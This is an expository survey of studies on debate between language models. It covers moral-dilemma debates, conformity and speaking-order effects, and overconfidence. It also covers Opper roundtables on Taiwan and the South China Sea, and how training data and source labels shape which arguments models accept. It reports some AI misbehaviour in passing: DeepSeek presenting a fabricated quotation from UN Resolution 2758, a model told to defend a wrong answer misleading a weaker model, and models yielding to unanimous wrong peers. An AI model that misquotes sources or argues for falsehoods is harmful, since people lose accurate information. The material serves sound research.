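In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, pairs of models often disagreed at first but usually reached agreement. The researchers chose 1,000 posts that had most divided human commenters in a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model in a pair picked one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that everyone was. If the verdicts differed, each model read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

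| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Starting disagreements that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | about 76% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | 63% |

(The published figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103 percent, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

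GPT almost never changed its first verdict. In its debates with Claude, it did so on 3.1 percent of all dilemmas, while Claude did so on 28.2 percent. Against Gemini, GPT changed its verdict on 0.6 percent, or six dilemmas out of 1,000, while Gemini changed on 41.2 percent. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, they changed at similar rates, 34.1 and 33.3 percent respectively. On the dilemmas where GPT and Gemini initially disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict 89 percent of the time and GPT about 1 percent of the time.

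Part of the explanation is that Gemini's verdicts were unstable even without an opponent. Its verdicts on the same dilemmas outside a debate matched its opening verdicts in the debate only about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for GPT. The debate instructions alone roughly doubled how often Gemini cleared the writer of blame, from about 27 percent to 51 percent. If Gemini was nearly undecided between two verdicts, even a modest argument from GPT could reasonably have changed its verdict.

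The effect of speaking order is harder to defend as good reasoning. When the models answered in turn instead of at the same time, GPT became the one that yielded. Almost 90 percent of debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first, but only about 40 percent did when GPT spoke first. That 40 percent is well below the 66 percent of dilemmas on which the two agreed without seeing each other's answers, so reading GPT's verdict first seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree with it.

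When all three models debated in turn, they reached agreement on nearly every dilemma, but the speaking order affected the verdict. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70 percent of debates found the writer not at fault, and this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Because changing the order adds no evidence about who was at fault, the results strongly support the influence view, at least for these models.

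The instructions also affected how often GPT and Gemini agreed. By default, the researchers told the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to change position just to agree, and the two failed to reach agreement on 17.4 percent of dilemmas. That share fell to 7.3 percent when the researchers told the models to give agreement equal weight, and rose to 23.9 percent when they told them to concentrate on convincing their opponent.

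The models' stated reasons tended to converge along with their verdicts. Another model tagged each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30 to 60 percent, compared with 6 to 17 percent in debates that ended without agreement. Claude and Gemini often took up values that GPT had mentioned first. GPT's reasons may have persuaded them, but a model that adopts a verdict for any reason has to justify it, and its justification will probably resemble its opponent's.

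The researchers also paired the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 with each of the three American ones. DeepSeek cleared the writer on 91 percent of dilemmas, compared with 79 to 85 percent for GPT and 51 to 52 percent for Gemini. DeepSeek was closer to GPT than Gemini was, so national origin evidently wasn't the main divide on everyday morals. DeepSeek also seldom changed its verdict. Once it had given one, its odds of giving it again were almost ten times higher, similar to GPT. Unlike GPT, it didn't yield when it spoke second. If another model had already given a verdict in the same round, DeepSeek's odds of giving that verdict were halved.

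A model that readily changes its verdict can still fail to reach agreement. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdicts more than any other model tested, up to 45 percent of the time, but 28 to 31 percent of its debates ended without agreement. The larger 70B version failed to reach agreement in 8 to 15 percent of its debates.

It isn't clear why these models moved so much more than Qian's. The researchers describe their models as outdated because newer ones reason before they answer, and newer models may change position less readily. They also ran each experiment only once. The dilemmas were unusually evenly balanced, and a model may change its verdict on a dispute between strangers more easily than its view on women's education. Separating these explanations would require both generations of model to debate the same questions under the same rules.

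### Rising confidence and repeated arguments

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, assigned ten models to opposite sides of six policy motions. After each of three speeches, they privately asked each model how likely it was to win. Only one side can win, so across many debates the estimates should average 50 percent. The estimates averaged 73 percent after the opening speeches and 83 percent after the closing ones. In 62 percent of the 60 debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75 percent chance of winning.

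Confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64 to 75 percent. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, average confidence started at 50 percent but still rose to 57. In another version, each side could see the other's stated confidence, and the average rose from 64 to 74 percent.

Agents who meet Aumann's assumptions could not behave like this. If they had a common prior about who would win, their estimates of their own chances of winning would average 50 percent in every round, whatever arguments they had heard. The rise in the models' estimates is also predictable, which violates the martingale property.

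But a model can grow more confident of winning without becoming more convinced of the position it is arguing. Prasad and Nguyen assigned each model a side and didn't ask whether it agreed. For the border dispute, their result suggests that a model told to argue the southern case will overestimate how well it is doing. It may then be slower to concede, although their experiment didn't give models that option.

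Debaters who repeat themselves also give each other little reason to change position, because a Bayesian should not count a repeated argument twice, just as they should not count a copied document twice. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) measured repetition in 426 debates, on 71 motions in each of the six official UN languages. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 shared the eight turns of each debate, again on assigned sides. Another model split every turn into separate arguments. Lai then converted each argument's main claim into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured its similarity to the closest earlier claim in the same debate, and averaged these similarities.

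Chinese was the only language that scored as more repetitive than English on all three systems Lai used to represent meaning. The difference, about 0.05 on a scale where identical claims score 1, appeared for all four models and was clearest among the closest matches. About 14 percent of the Chinese arguments passed the threshold for the most repetitive tenth, compared with 6 percent of the English ones.

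Much of this gap may come from how the systems represent Chinese text. When Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and measured them again, the gap on the main system fell from 0.047 to 0.009, or to 0.014 when compared with English debates that had been translated out of English and back. The score also can't distinguish a speaker who restates a claim from one who restates it to rebut it, and it matched human judgments of individual pairs only weakly. Instructing the debaters to add something new in every turn made the debates less repetitive in all six languages but didn't clearly narrow the gap.

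Two national models that debate in Chinese may therefore exchange slightly fewer new arguments per turn than they would in English. Lai's debates can't show whether this makes agreement less likely, because each model had to keep its assigned side.

### Taiwan and the South China Sea

No controlled experiment appears to have had American and Chinese models debate an issue on which they start opposed, although Guey and colleagues found that they disagree about Taiwan. The closest evidence comes from a public website run by Opper, a company that provides access to many AI models. Visitors set a question and a list of possible answers, and the models first vote independently. If they disagree, each model reads all the others' votes, reasons and names, then votes once more (Wunderlich, *About the AI Roundtable*).

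Across three debates by Opper on whether Taiwan is a country, only one of 17 votes changed. In *Taiwan is a country*, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro initially voted yes, while Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro voted no. Claude switched to yes after the exchange. In *Is Taiwan a country*, Claude debated five Chinese models, and the vote was tied 3–3. *台湾は国ですか*, which asks the same question in Japanese, ended with five votes for "a country" and one, from DeepSeek V3.2, for "one China".

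DeepSeek's models did not give in, even though they ended up alone against four opponents in one debate and five in another. A simple conformity rule would have predicted that they would. Their resistance is consistent with DeepSeek's low conformity in the moral debates, and also with a developer's rule that fixes the answer on Taiwan. The transcripts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

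However, the models didn't divide neatly by country. In the 3–3 tie, DeepSeek V4 Flash voted yes while DeepSeek V4 Pro voted no, and two versions of the Chinese model Kimi also took opposite sides. A separate debate, also titled *Is Taiwan a country*, ended with four Chinese models tied, Kimi and GLM against DeepSeek and Qwen. In Opper's *Is Taiwan a country?*, a poll without debate, the American models Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron voted no.

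Even the one change of vote may not have resulted from persuasion. Claude Opus 4.7 voted yes in the poll, where it saw no other model's answer, and defended a yes vote throughout the 3–3 tie. Its opening "no" in the debate with GPT and the others may have been a chance departure from its usual answer, and its switch a return to that answer. These are single runs, so a proper test would have to repeat each debate many times and also check how often Claude changes its vote when it reconsiders alone.

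Most of the disagreement was about the meaning of "country". Both sides accepted that Taiwan governs itself and that few states formally recognize it. The yes voters applied the Montevideo Convention, under which a state needs a population, a territory, a government and the capacity for foreign relations. The no voters held that a state also needs recognition by other states. No archive could settle which definition was right, but the models could have agreed on a joint text that stated the shared facts and left out the word "country".

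Readers can check one of the models' disagreements. DeepSeek's models argued that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 recognizes Beijing as the government of all China, "including Taiwan". Gemini and Claude replied that the resolution only decided who holds China's seat at the UN. The resolution doesn't mention Taiwan, but in the last round, when no other model could correct it, DeepSeek V3.2 put the phrase in quotation marks as if it were part of the text.

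The South China Sea debate, Opper's *南シナ海は誰のもの?* ("Who Owns the South China Sea?"), came closer to full agreement, with all five final votes going to the Philippines. In its last reply, Grok mentioned that Kimi had voted for China, so Kimi may have changed its answer. But six models took part and only five votes counted, so Kimi may instead have cast no valid final vote. The agreed answer is also strange. Grok cited a 2016 arbitration ruling that upheld Philippine rights in the country's economic zone, which is only part of the sea. Grok also acknowledged in that reply that no single nation owns the sea outright, but the list of answers contained only individual claimants.

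## Whether a checkable answer brings debaters together

Most experiments on debate use exam questions or mathematics problems, so researchers can measure both how often debaters agree and how often they agree on the right answer. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separately measures the share of initial disagreements that end in consensus and the share of those consensuses that are correct. The debaters don't have the answer key, so a right answer can lead them to agree only if it is easier to defend than a wrong one or if one of them can look it up.

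Models quickly reach agreement on questions with checkable answers. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate removed almost all the disagreement in a panel of models, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the disagreement disappeared because models changed their answers on a second attempt or matched the answers they were shown. A verifier's vote could correct some errors before the debate but none afterwards, because it could not overturn a unanimous decision.

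### Why agreement can grow while accuracy stands still

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) explain this in *Debate or Vote* with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round, the agent reads its own and its peers' latest answers, and adds 1 to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

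Suppose three such agents all read one another's answers. After the first round, they are in one of four positions:

| Right answers among the three | Chance | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their chances, is exactly 0.6, which is where the agents began. In general, if an agent has S counts in total, believes in the right answer with probability p and reads n answers from agents whose average belief is p̄, then

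$$E[\text{new belief}] = \frac{S\,p + n\,\bar p}{S + n}.$$

This equals p whenever p̄ equals p, which is the symmetry condition in Choi and colleagues' theorem. The condition makes the belief a martingale. Identical agents who all read one another meet it in every round because they keep adding the same counts.

The result is stronger than the martingale property of an ordinary Bayesian, which concerns only the agent's own expectations. Someone who knew the right answer would normally expect evidence to move an agent toward it, as the archive documents moved the doubter. In this model even that person would expect no movement on average, because the peers' answers are random draws from beliefs the agent already shares.

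The chance that all three agents give the same answer rises from 28 percent to 31 percent after they debate, but each is still right 60 percent of the time on average. The accuracy of a majority vote falls slightly, from 64.8 percent on their first answers to 64.2 percent after one round of debate. Voting works because independent errors partly cancel, and debate makes the agents' errors less independent.

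The condition can fail if the agents don't all read one another. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, each starting with one count for the right answer and one for a wrong one. The end agents read only themselves and the middle agent. If only one end agent gives the right answer in the first round, the agents' beliefs in that answer become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's expected belief then falls slightly, from 0.40 to 0.39, because its neighbors' average is lower. Its belief moves toward that average whether or not the average is closer to the truth.

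The same arithmetic applies to two opposed models. Suppose the southern-trained model starts with nine counts for "north" and one for "south", the northern-trained model starts with the reverse, and each reads both answers every round. Both models add the same counts, so the difference between their counts for "north" stays at eight while their totals grow. The gap between their beliefs shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 after five rounds and to 0.1 after 35. The expected average of the two beliefs stays at 0.5, regardless of which army crossed first. If one model starts with four times as many counts in the same proportions, the average moves toward that model's initial belief, much as it moves toward the more stubborn model's under DeGroot's rule.

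Choi and colleagues' experiments fit the theory fairly well. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B through five rounds of debate on seven sets of questions. The average agent's accuracy changed by about a point or less on four sets and fell by four to nine points on the other three. A simple vote on the first answers averaged 77 percent across the seven sets, compared with 74 percent for the best form of debate. They also found that faulty grading can make debate look better than it is. On school mathematics problems, debate beat a vote by 75 to 67 percent when answers were extracted from the models' replies with an older method, but the vote won by 94 to 89 percent when the answer format was fixed.

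The researchers then added an outside check that kept an agent from changing its answer once it was right. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71 to 83 percent. Some of this gain is automatic, since lucky guesses also became permanent. But the result gives an idea of how much debaters could gain from an archive or a calculation that confirms a right answer as soon as someone proposes it.

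### What can pull debaters toward the truth

The counting model gives every answer the same weight, regardless of the argument for it. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, contrast it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate raises expected accuracy if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. They consider the two results compatible because debate is neutral when the agents have only the same beliefs to share, but can correct errors when one of them contributes something informative. But *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) reports that in mathematics debates, a model can move toward a wrong answer even when its peers have supplied useful solutions.

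Confidence can also break the symmetry if it tracks correctness. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and weight one another's answers by it. They prove that if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the three-agent example, if right answers are the confident ones and add two counts while wrong answers add one, the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.66 in one round. If the counts are swapped because the wrong answers are the confident ones, it drops to 0.53.

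Zhu and colleagues had to train their models to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence stated by other models. After this training, debate among copies of Qwen2.5-7B beat a simple vote on all eight tests, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. The training relied on questions with known answers. On a question about a disputed border, a model's confidence may mostly reflect how often its national press repeated a claim, and weighting by confidence would then favor the side whose press repeated its claim more often.

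They also found that a wider range of first answers helps because it makes a right answer more likely to be present at the start, though it doesn't change how agents revise their beliefs. When they chose the most varied five of ten candidate answers, the share of debates that began with at least one right answer rose from 79 to 91 percent. This is a point in favor of opposed corpora, since two models that learned different histories are less likely to make the same mistake.

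A third source of drift is an agent's own criticism of what it reads. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this criticism to Choi's model as extra counts. Suppose each of three agents believes in the right answer with probability 0.6 and adds one such count, which goes to the right answer with probability 0.8. The expected belief then rises by the difference of 0.2 divided by the new total of nine counts, or about 0.02. If the difference stays at 0.2, the next round adds only about 0.015, because the total has grown to 13. Meanwhile, the agents' errors become more alike because they read the same arguments. By Liu and colleagues' formula, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent voters. Debate should therefore help most in the first rounds and may do harm later. Liu and colleagues observed roughly this pattern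 on three of four mathematics tests.

Researchers trained models to judge between conflicting solutions that the models themselves had written. One round of debate among copies of Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 points below a vote on the first answers after ordinary training, but 4.9 points above such a vote after debate training. Models can evidently learn to prefer sound arguments, at least in mathematics, where a program can check every answer.

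### Re-thinking, other people's answers and other people's reasons

Hao and colleagues made the most careful attempt to find out why models change their answers, using five copies of GPT-4o. The copies first answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions separately. The researchers then followed up 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered these again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time. It reconsidered once alone, once after seeing its peers' answers, and once after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The five copies and 1,040 questions gave 5,200 cases.

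| What the copy did | Share of cases | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when it reconsidered alone | 37.0% | 727 | 452 |
| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers | 18.5% | 349 | 295 |
| Kept it in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 9.4% | 146 | 166 |
| Kept it in all three conditions | 32.4% | – | – |
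| Other patterns | 2.8% | – | – |

Re-thinking accounts for 57 percent of the changes in the first three rows, the peers' answers for 28 percent and their reasoning for 14 percent. The figure for reasoning is a minimum, because a copy that the reasoning would have persuaded counts under re-thinking if it also changed its answer when re-thinking alone, and under the peers' answers if seeing those answers was enough to change its own.

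Copies were somewhat more likely to switch to the right answer than away from it. Hao and colleagues compared copies that started out wrong but had at least one peer with the right answer against copies that started out right, adjusting for how many peers agreed with each. When copies saw only their peers' answers, 33 percent of the first group adopted the right answer and 24 percent of the second adopted a wrong one. When they also saw the reasoning, the figures were 40 and 32 percent. Seeing the reasoning therefore made copies more likely to switch in both directions, while the right answer's advantage stayed between eight and nine points.

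The number of peers with the right answer mattered more. In a separate test, the researchers chose copies that had started with a wrong answer and controlled how many of their four peers gave the right one. With no right peer, 6 percent of the copies ended up right. With one right peer and three that shared a wrong answer, 14 percent did. This rose to 61 percent with two right peers and 89 percent with three. A majority is reasonable evidence when its members are independent, but copies of one model are not. In the main experiment, almost half of the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong on their own had no peer with the right answer.

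Sharing their reasoning did not make the copies more accurate as a group. A majority vote after full debate was right on 77.35 percent of the 4,900 questions, the same as a vote after each copy had reconsidered alone, and the debate used 57 percent more text.

The history and law questions are the closest these tests come to national disputes, and GPT-4o gave way on them about as often as it did overall. Where its answer had been stable alone, it adopted a peer's answer without seeing reasons in 27.5 percent of history cases and 25.5 percent of law cases, compared with 29.3 percent overall. Models differ greatly in how stable they are alone: on their own disputed questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers without any peer, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent.

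A model can also keep a right answer for poor reasons. In *Silent Dissent*, scripted peers unanimously gave wrong answers to factual questions. The small model Qwen3.5-4B went along with them on 8 percent of the questions when it could see its own earlier answer, but on 89 percent when that answer was hidden. When it held firm, it seems to have mostly been repeating what it had already said.

### When one debater knows more

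Two national models will rarely know equally much about a question. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, put two copies of one model in a panel with a visitor, a different model, and compared the copies' progress with that of three copies debating among themselves. In nine pairings, all on mathematics, the copies' gain after one exchange was close to a simple product:

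$$\text{gain} \approx \text{visitor's lead in accuracy} \times \text{uptake}.$$

Uptake is how often a copy that was wrong became right when the visitor had the right answer. For example, Qwen-7B was right on 58.7 percent of a set of hard problems and Gemma-3-12B on 67.8 percent, a lead of 9.1 points. Multiplying that lead by the uptake of 62 percent gives 5.7 points, and Qwen actually gained 7.9. When the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B replaced Gemma, the lead grew to 21.5 points, uptake stayed at about 60 percent and Qwen gained 16.9. Nilayam and colleagues warn that the product fits the gains partly by construction, because a large lead usually means many questions on which only the visitor is right. But the formula from the nine pairings, with the uptake they had measured for Gemma, predicted that Qwen would gain 15.1 points from the stronger visitor, reasonably close to the actual 16.9.

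Qwen took on few new errors when it debated an honest, stronger model. It abandoned a right answer in 4.7 percent of cases with Gemma and 2.2 percent with GPT-OSS, compared with 2.1 percent when it debated only copies of itself. Debating a weaker model led to more new errors. On factual questions that take several steps to answer, copies of Gemma debated with Qwen, which was 10.8 points less accurate. Gemma's rate of correcting wrong answers rose by 9.7 points, but its rate of abandoning right ones rose by 9.3 points, so its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. Gemma readily adopted Qwen's answers but did not distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones well enough.

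The benefit also depends on the visiting model arguing honestly. When the researchers told GPT-OSS to defend a plausible wrong answer, Qwen lost 6 points after four exchanges instead of gaining 21. A capable model trained to defend a false official account could do similar harm to a weaker opponent, though these mathematics panels can't show how much.

This kind of debate also seems poor at combining what each side alone knows, which is a problem if models trained on opposed corpora are to know more together than either does separately. In the five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could check this, the panel's majority never did better than the visitor's best score within that panel, while picking out every right answer that any member gave would have added 5 to 23 points. The debates passed on the stronger model's knowledge but lost much of what only the weaker one knew. If one model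 is better on every topic, it is simpler to ask that model. But in a border dispute, each may be better on its own country's archives, so the debate would need to combine their knowledge.

### Which parts of a national dispute can be checked

Most national disputes mix questions of fact that someone could check with questions that no record answers. In the border dispute, they might divide like this:

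| Part of the dispute | What could settle it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| When each army crossed | Dated orders, radio logs, foreign observers' reports | Whether an earlier raid counts as the start of the war |
| What the border treaty says | The signed copies | What an ambiguous clause allows |
| How many people died | Hospital registers, burial records, excavations | Deaths nobody recorded, and who counts as a civilian |
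| Who had a legitimate claim to the province | No record could | Whether old title, residence or a vote should decide |
| Who was to blame | No record could | How to weigh provocation against invasion |

The experiments on exam questions apply, with caution, to the middle column. They suggest that opposed models would soon agree on a date or a death toll, and that their agreement alone would be poor evidence that the answer is right. *TRACE* (2026) recommends treating convergence among models with correlated errors as nearly uninformative unless something outside the debate supports it. For questions in this column, such support is often available. In the Taiwan debate, a model with access to the text of Resolution 2758 could have shown at once that it doesn't contain the phrase DeepSeek put in quotation marks. Both sides must still accept the document as genuine, but they usually will if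 it is a published treaty or resolution.

Agreement on the facts settles the question of blame only if both models already apply the same standard. Suppose a dated log convinces them that the northern army crossed first. If both blame whichever side crosses first, they should now agree that the north is to blame. But the northern-trained model may also have learned that the south had blockaded a river port for a month, and may treat the crossing as a response. It can then fully accept the log and still blame the south, because the log removes only one of the several reasons its corpus gave for that verdict.

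Debaters can also lose agreed facts before they reach a verdict. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents discussed everyday moral cases that a single model had judged correctly from the full facts. Facts dropped out during the discussion, and the group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2 percent of the cases. Showing both models a written list of the agreed facts again before they discuss blame might prevent some of this.

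An experimenter can test for a shared standard before the debate by asking each model which findings would change its verdict on blame. The northern-trained model might answer that it would blame the north if the north had crossed first. If the log then shows that the north did cross first, and the model gives a new reason to blame the south, its verdict never depended on the order of crossing.

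## Whether different training changes which arguments a model accepts

Two models can use a dated log to settle who crossed the border first only if they give it about the same weight. In the theory of lasting disagreement, two models read identical reports from one news agency and still disagree because they treat the agency as more or less reliable. Only experiments can show whether training produces such differences in real language models. In such experiments, researchers can keep a claim fixed and change the reasons given for it, or keep the text fixed and change its apparent author.

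### Two encyclopedias and one set of arguments

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They fine-tuned (trained further) copies of two Qwen models on either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, which is written by xAI's Grok model and, they note, leans further right. Both sets of text covered the same 52,304 political articles, and the training settings were the same. Each copy then discussed political propositions with simulated users whose outlooks ranged from radical left to radical right.

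A left-wing user usually defends a left-wing conclusion, so a model that agrees with such users may do so because it shares their conclusions. To separate a user's outlook from the conclusion, the researchers took 62 propositions from the Political Compass questionnaire and had another model write arguments for and against each one from every political outlook. For example, a radical-left user might oppose the proposition that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver profits to its shareholders because companies exploit workers, and a radical-right user might oppose it because it weakens national industry. In the border dispute, two users could both argue that the north crossed first, one describing a planned invasion and the other an attempt to reopen a blockaded port.

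A reply counts as acceptance if the model endorses the user's position without meaningful reservation. Changing sides is a stricter measure because the model has to start on the opposite side of the proposition and finish on the user's. In more than half of these conversations, the model started out agreeing with the user about the proposition, so it could accept the argument without changing its position.

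The researchers first tested four models without the extra training. When users chose their own positions, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 36.5 percentage points more often than right-wing users'. When the position was held fixed, the gap was 13.6 points. Much of the original gap was therefore probably due to the models favoring left-wing users' conclusions, but the users' reasons mattered too. When a model started on the opposite side from the user, left-wing users were also 9.4 points more likely than right-wing users to change its side.

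Over five turns, the models' acceptance rose from 40 to 68 percent for progressive positions and from 7 to 27 percent for conservative ones, but these gaps remained. The prompts told users to keep pressing their case, so pressure may explain part of the rise. But the models also favored left-leaning users when two opposed users took part in the same conversation, so they weren't simply agreeing with whoever was speaking.

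The extra training considerably changed how much more often the model accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing users. The table shows this gap in percentage points for each version, with the position fixed.

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Trained on Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Trained on Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

Neither Grokipedia figure is distinguishable from zero. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, so the fairest measure of the effect of Grokipedia's content is the difference between the two trained versions, about 14 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger. The arguments were the same for every version, so better-written left-wing arguments can't explain the change.

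This is good evidence that training text can change which reasons a model accepts for the same conclusion. That is closer to a change in likelihoods than in the prior, although "likelihood" is a loose fit because many of the propositions are about values. The models were fairly small, and they were trained on the encyclopedias last, which probably gave that text more influence than it would have had earlier in training. Elbouanani and colleagues report how the training affected acceptance, but not how often the models changed sides.

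The Wikipedia versions still favored left-wing reasons, while the Grokipedia versions treated the two sides about equally, so the trained versions don't have opposite biases either. In the news agency example, by contrast, the two models disagree about whether the same information is evidence for a side or against it.

Most importantly, the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions talked only to simulated users, whose positions and arguments the researchers had assigned, and never debated each other. A model that has become more willing to accept right-wing reasons may still not offer any itself, so these results don't show whether the two versions would have disagreed much, let alone whether they would have reached agreement.

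### Personas that share a model

Researchers usually simulate political opponents by giving one model two personas. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) reported an early problem with this method. They had GPT-3.5 play a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated party, and repeatedly asked each to rate the seriousness of problems such as gun violence and climate change. The ratings from the American with no party hardly changed, while the partisans' ratings drifted toward that agent's, even in debates it didn't take part in. Two Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate, although studies of people have found that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

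Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the position that the personas drifted toward. They interviewed a Republican persona on the small model Mistral 7B and fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its answers. The personas' views shifted with the model's, although their instructions stayed the same. Before fine-tuning, the unaffiliated agent's rating of the problem of racism averaged 8.4 out of 10 at the end of debates on the subject. Afterward, it averaged between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how much of the model the training could alter.

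A follow-up by Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, found that Republican personas drifted toward neutral and Democratic positions on several other models, while Democratic personas mostly kept their positions. But when two Republicans debated illegal immigration with a neutral agent present, their views hardened, as did those of pairs of Democrats on gun violence and abortion. When the debaters ran on different models, the neutral agent was no more likely to side with the partisan that shared its model, perhaps because the models already had similar slants.

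Agreement between two personas on one model is therefore weak evidence about whether models trained on opposed corpora would agree. The personas may have nearly the same anchor and converge whatever they say to each other, while separately trained models may have anchors that are far apart.

Groups of personas may reach the same split of opinion even when their members can't hear each other. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six recent models the profiles of Korean citizens and had them discuss policy in groups of six. Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides over three rounds. The researchers then repeated the exercise with each agent seeing only its own earlier turns. For five of the six models, the groups finished with nearly the same average split as in the discussions.

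They also built agents from the survey records of people who took part in a 2017 public deliberation on two unfinished nuclear reactors. By the end of that deliberation, 59 percent of the participants who took a side favored resuming construction. With all six models, most of the agents ended up in favor of halting it, both in discussion and in sealed monologues. The agents' agreement therefore seems to reflect the models' own leanings more than the arguments the agents exchanged.

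Human groups normally converge somewhat too, but *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark that compares agents with human groups, found that agents running on Llama 3.1 8B converged much more. On its measure of private opinions, they converged more than three times as much as people did. Fine-tuning the model on human conversations brought convergence close to the human level.

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much of this movement comes from the opponent. Their model resembles the anchor rule, except that both pulls fade as the debate goes on. In simplified form, agent i's opinion x moves in round t by

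$$\Delta x_i(t) = \alpha\, e^{-t/\tau_1}\,\big(x_j - x_i\big) + \beta\, e^{-t/\tau_2}\,\big(b - x_i\big).$$

Here j is the opponent and b is the anchor. The full version also accounts for a tendency to agree with any statement and for the influence of the opening speaker. Across 12 topics, the pull toward b explained more of the movement than any other factor in all six models tested. The opponent's influence was relatively larger for GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because those models moved so little overall.

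The same study includes what may be the closest thing so far to a debate between models trained on opposed corpora. Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of the model Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages expressing a different level of agreement that the issue is important. They used these versions to reinforce the opinions assigned to the debaters. Without fine-tuning, even a debater told to strongly disagree tended to move toward agreement. After fine-tuning, that debater tended to move toward disagreement, so separate training had drawn the two sides toward different opinions. The debaters also tended to respond more to each other. But each version was trained on only 725 opinionated messages about one topic, far less than a national corpus, and the prompts had also assigned each debater its side.

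### Which speakers a model believes

None of these experiments measures trust in a source, which is where the two readers of the news agency differ. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) measured it by giving models conflicting information from different kinds of sources and recording which information they preferred. Overall, the models ranked governments first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models with different training can therefore share a ranking of source types, but that ranking gives no reason to believe one government over the other when the two contradict each other in a border dispute.

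A model's nationality can affect which statements it accepts. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements the models had written. When no author was named, each model's average agreement with every model's statements was above 90 percent. On Taiwan, however, DeepSeek's average agreement was 92 percent with its own statements but 56 percent with those written by xAI's Grok 2.

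All four models agreed less with the same statements when told that "a person from China" had written them. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, the Chinese model. On international politics, its agreement fell by about 24 percentage points compared with no named author, while Grok 2's fell by about 14 and OpenAI's by less than 3. For one statement supporting Taiwan's independence, DeepSeek's agreement was 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was from China. Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should uphold the One-China principle. This looks more like a rule about what Chinese speakers may say than distrust of Chinese sources, and telling DeepSeek where its opponent comes from could easily trigger it in a debate.

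A label can make an argument less persuasive even if it doesn't mention nationality. Jang and colleagues showed their nuclear-reactor agents an argument against their current position and varied only its apparent source. Every model changed sides less often when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no source. When it was labeled as the agent's own previous turn, 81 to 93 percent changed sides. In a debate, a good argument from an opponent may therefore be less persuasive than the same argument in an unsigned document.

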